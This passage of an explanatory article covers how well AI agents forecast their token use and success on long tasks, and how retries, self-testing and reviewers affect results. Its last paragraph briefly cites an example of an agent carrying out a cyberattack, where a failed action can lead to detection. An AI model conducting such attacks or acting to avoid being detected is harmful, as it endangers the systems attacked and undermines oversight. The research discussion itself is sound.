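For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the program's average error before a run was 144,000 tokens, against 152,000 for the model's own forecasts. During the run, the program's error fell to 80,000 and the model's to 126,000. Across all the models and tasks, the program was on average slightly worse than the best competing method before a run, but its error was 28 percent lower during one, so its advantage came mainly from using what had already happened in the run.

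Ouyang and colleagues also compared these methods with a baseline that always guesses the median from earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 on the same tasks, they averaged the errors over four kinds of forecast, for single calls and whole runs. The model's own forecasts had 94 percent of the baseline's error, and the program's had 69 percent. A user with records of similar runs would therefore lose little accuracy by using the median instead of the model's forecast.

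### How agents succeed at long tasks anyway

Most benchmarks don't penalize failure, so an agent should attempt every task even if it expects to fail. An agent also doesn't have to foresee its mistakes if it can notice and correct them. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about 17 percent of its rounds testing and checking its work, after spending 34 percent writing and debugging the fix. The agent can use a failed test to work out what to change next, even if it had been certain that its first version would work.

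Retrying can also make up for a poor forecast. Suppose an agent succeeds on 35 percent of attempts and a perfect test identifies its successes. If attempts are independent, it will succeed within three attempts 73 percent of the time. The gain is smaller when some tasks are harder than others. If the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time on half of the tasks and 10 percent on the rest, three attempts raise its success rate only to about 60 percent.

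The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on how well the agent can recognize a failed solution. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviewers gave 72 percent of the failed solutions at least a 70 percent chance of being correct. If an agent stopped at the first solution that such a reviewer approved, and the reviewer approved every correct one, three independent attempts would raise its success rate from 35 percent to only about 43 percent. Reviewers told to search for bugs were overconfident in 45 percent of the failures, and with them the success rate would rise to about 52 percent. These reviewers could not run the code, so an agent with good tests should do better.

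Agents that do more work do not always get better results. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared agents' scores on each task under the shortest and longest time requests, which typically differed by a factor of 16. Scores were the same in nearly two thirds of tasks and rose with the longest request in only about a quarter. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, and that accuracy stopped rising beyond a moderate level of token use.

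Better forecasts would be most useful for deciding when to give up. The eight models generally used more tokens on tasks that none of them solved than on tasks that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models lack a reliable way to recognize tasks they cannot solve, so they keep exploring and retrying.

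Retrying doesn't help if the first failure does lasting harm. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack, where a failed action can lead to detection. Such an agent would be more dangerous if it could predict which actions would fail.
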